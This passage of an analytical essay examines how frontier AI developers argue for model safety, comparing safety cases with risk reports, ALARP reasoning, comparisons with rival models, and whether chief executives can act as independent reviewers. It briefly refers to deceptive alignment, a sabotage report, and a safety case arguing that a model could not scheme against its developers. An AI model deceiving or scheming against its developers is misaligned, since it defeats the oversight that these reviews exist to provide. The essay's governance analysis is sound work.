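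Feakins and colleagues base their criticism mostly on research papers and on frameworks from 2025 or earlier, so they do not assess the Risk Report or version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. Their sample argument covers only two dangers, weapons and deceptive alignment, and leaves some parts undeveloped. It shows how developers could organise the evidence, but not whether they could obtain it. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many quantitative methods may not work for systems as unpredictable as large AI models.

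### The case for something looser

Some researchers have chosen a narrower kind of safety case for AI. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt their method to training. Hilton and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, discuss separate components such as a "pretraining safety case". This approach is practical for a young technology because a team can argue about the stage it understands without waiting for a complete theory. Feakins and colleagues reply that the stages affect one another, so the overall case can be unsound even if each separate argument looks sound.

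Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's change on insiders, goes furthest in arguing for a looser document. He wants companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for support for that conclusion, and its members may hesitate to write that they do not know.

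Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing a bad one. Both can be right, since the Nimrod inquiry found that an industry with decades of practice had produced the kind of document Greenblatt fears. When nobody can yet show that a model is safe, a candid report of the danger is more useful than a strained argument for its safety. But a report cannot replace a rule about when to stop, so the company has to set that rule elsewhere.

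The name also matters because AI researchers recommend safety cases partly for their success with reactors and aircraft. Feakins and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if AI developers adopt none of the techniques behind that success. Anthropic avoids the problem by calling its document a risk report. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" and would have a stronger claim to it if it required some of the evidence that is now optional.

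### Whether rivals' models belong in the argument

All three AI companies allow comparisons with rivals in some form, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot show that its aircraft is safe by arguing that a competitor's crashes more often. The companies' best defence is that passengers can avoid a badly built aircraft, but everyone is exposed to an attacker who picks the least protected AI model. Google DeepMind accordingly writes that some protections are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole".

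British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A rival's model can affect that calculation. Suppose a filter would prevent ten attacks if a model were the only one of its kind. If nine of the ten attackers would instead switch to an equally capable rival with no filter, the filter prevents only one attack, and the company may decide that it is not worth the cost.

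The rival can make the same calculation. If both leave out the filter, all ten attacks go ahead, even though filters at both companies would have stopped them.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" excludes a competitor's risk if the competitor relaxed its protections because Anthropic had released a model.

ALARP is difficult to apply when the possible harm is human extinction. Safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, so if extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases this problem because it lets an owner stop when further measures cost too much. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP helps only if the company treats the severity of extinction as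 finite.

A comparison with rivals can support the claim that holding back a model would do little good, but not the claim that the model is acceptably safe. A company should keep these claims separate. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk largely ensures this, but a reader of Google DeepMind's safety case may be unable to tell how much its conclusion depends on the comparison with rivals.

### Whether a chief executive can be a reviewer

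Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sends each Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for "final review and approval". This combines checking whether the report's argument holds with deciding whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In safety engineering, the second decision belongs to a duty holder, or risk owner. A chief executive is a natural choice for that role because he controls the budget and answers for the outcome.

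Letting him do both has some advantages, because he can read passages that outsiders never see and order more tests immediately. But if he finds a serious flaw, his company loses time and money. When he approves a report, outsiders can't tell whether he found the argument convincing or wanted to meet the launch date.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers bar the reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, which excludes teams whose success depends entirely on working with AI companies. Neither Anthropic's chief executive nor an employee such as the Responsible Scaling Officer could meet these conditions.

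OpenAI separates review from decision-making through its Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive appoints the group's members. Google DeepMind does not identify its reviewer, so it is hard to assess whether the reviewer is independent.

Independence does not guarantee a good review. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had not done its job properly. But outsiders have found problems in AI companies' arguments that the companies had missed, as METR did in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, external reviewers raised substantial new concerns about the scope of a public Google DeepMind safety case and its use in decisions. The safety case argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers.

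An outside review is most useful before the decision, but Anthropic's normally comes after it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust review a report, and that it may require this later.
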